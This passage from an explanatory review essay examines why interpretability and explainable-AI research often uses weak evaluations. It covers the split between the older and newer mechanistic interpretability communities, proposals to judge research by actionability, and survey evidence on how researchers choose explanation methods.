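Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them might reduce the danger. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed publication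 because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many researchers in the older community didn't know this work existed.

Saphra and Wiegreffe claim that the newer research repeated old debates about evidence, such as whether a correlation is enough, whether single neurons are the right thing to study, and how powerful a probe should be. They also point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, after much of the debate over attention and probes had taken place.

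By 2019, researchers had found that badly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues reported a comparable random control for SAEs in 2025, after Anthropic had run one on one-layer models. Anyone who knew the history of probes had good reason to try this control on larger models before relying on automated scores.

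Saphra and Wiegreffe's account has some limits. Wiegreffe took part in the debate over attention, and some of their evidence is social media posts by members of the older community complaining about the newer one. They do credit mechanistic researchers with using causal experiments to check claims about attention more often than earlier researchers did. They show that the two communities' methods and arguments overlapped, but not how much sooner the newer community would have adopted better tests if it had read the older work.

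### Judging research by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to treat actionability as a main criterion of success. By their definition, a piece of interpretability research is actionable if its findings guide decisions that serve some goal outside interpretability, and that people wouldn't otherwise have made. They rate this on two scales:

- Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies what to do. "Could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions score high.
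- Validation is how strong the evidence is that doing it helps.

They place the indirect-object circuit low on both scales. They place methods for editing facts in a model high on both, along with Anthropic's use of activations in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They still value work that scores low, because others may find a use for it. For example, an early account of a transformer's MLPs as a kind of memory led to work on editing facts.

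Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of such work mainly on incentives. A conference can accept a paper for a new method without evidence that the method is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Other areas of machine learning have similar problems, but researchers there must usually improve on an established benchmark. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly argue that deep learning could advance before anyone had a good theory of it because researchers could tell from accuracy scores what worked.

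The paper's own figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. That share is striking for a workshop devoted to the subject, but one reviewer's opinion was enough for a submission to count, and the people who submitted aren't typical of the field. The figure also can't show that incentives were the cause.

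Moshkovitz and colleagues' count seems to show the opposite, since 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate some practical benefit. But the standard was low. A paper only had to find a misleading pattern in the data, not show that a simpler method would have missed it. The two results are compatible if conferences reward papers for mentioning a use but don't require a serious test of it.

Orgad and colleagues also mention practical obstacles. Much research on language models studies single-token prediction, while real use involves long answers. The tools require specialist knowledge, and most need access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private for their most capable models.

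Their proposed tests depend on who is supposed to act. Developers who want to change a model should compare an interpretability method with prompting or further training, not just with other interpretability methods. They should also check that the change works in other settings and leaves unrelated abilities intact. For users, the tests are whether they make better decisions and whether the explanations are understandable and stable. For regulators, the test is whether a method makes audits and other oversight feasible at a reasonable cost.

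Orgad and colleagues argue, among other things, that practical success shows that a finding reflects how the model really works. This isn't always true, as the fact edits discussed earlier show. They partly address the problem by listing faithfulness as a separate test. For instance, if researchers think they have found the step where a model compares two items while sorting a list, they should be able to make the model swap those two items without moving the others.

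The paper answers three objections. One, from the interpretability researcher David Bau, defends curiosity-driven research much as DeepMind's critic did. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want actionability as a standard for the field but don't require every project to meet it. This avoids a direct conflict but doesn't settle how a reviewer should treat an excellent paper with no foreseeable use.

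Another objection is that only safety matters, and that helping developers improve performance could make AI more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes both safety and performance. People who hold the narrower view would have to count some "actionable" results as harmful, but the definition includes no way to do so.

Sceptics also doubt that the goal is achievable. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that they beat simpler alternatives. They reply that the research already has some uses, and that it is too early to give up on a field whose objects of study took their present form only in the last five years. Four of the paper's twelve authors (Mosbach, his co-author Mor Geva, Saphra and Wiegreffe) also worked on the two earlier studies, so it isn't independent support for them.

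### Documented and inferred causes

The best documented reason researchers avoid demanding tests is the resources these tests require. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) explains that user studies take time and money, so developers usually run them when a system is nearly finished. Sharkey and colleagues similarly attribute weak validation in mechanistic work to the time and mental effort that thorough validation takes.

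*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) considers human evaluation impractical for automated research by AI systems. One alternative it examines is checking whether an AI system reproduces the explanations in six published circuit studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues. Matching that study's explanation shows agreement with the earlier researchers, but the circuit they described was incomplete.

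Researchers also have principled reasons to avoid user studies. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, which puts more accurate explanations at a disadvantage. Others object to the low pay on the websites where researchers recruit participants. Even a team with unlimited money might therefore prefer automatic scores.

Training also affects how researchers evaluate explanations. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), most researchers in explainable AI haven't learned to design experiments with people. Those who have learned this often can't build the explanation methods, so they test simulated ones.

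The most direct evidence about the role of custom is a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues of 34 people, mostly academics, who had used explanation methods. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. Eighteen mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 16 mentioned popularity, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research. These answers are about choosing methods, and people may choose tests differently. But eight respondents hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check quality. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

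The evidence on publication rules is weaker. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the main natural language processing conferences used to restrict preprints, which discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting there and helps explain why the communities stayed apart. The claim that conferences' preference for new methods led researchers to choose weak tests is an inference. It is consistent with 77% of the papers offering a new method, but researchers might also propose new methods because they enjoy inventing them or think the old ones are bad. A stronger test would compare papers before and after a conference began to require comparisons with simple baselines.

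The claim that better communication would have led to better tests is also an inference. Researchers don't always follow advice they have read. Among the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected, 11 cited a 2017 paper by Tim Miller and two colleagues that criticised the lack of tests with people, but five of those 11 didn't include such a test.
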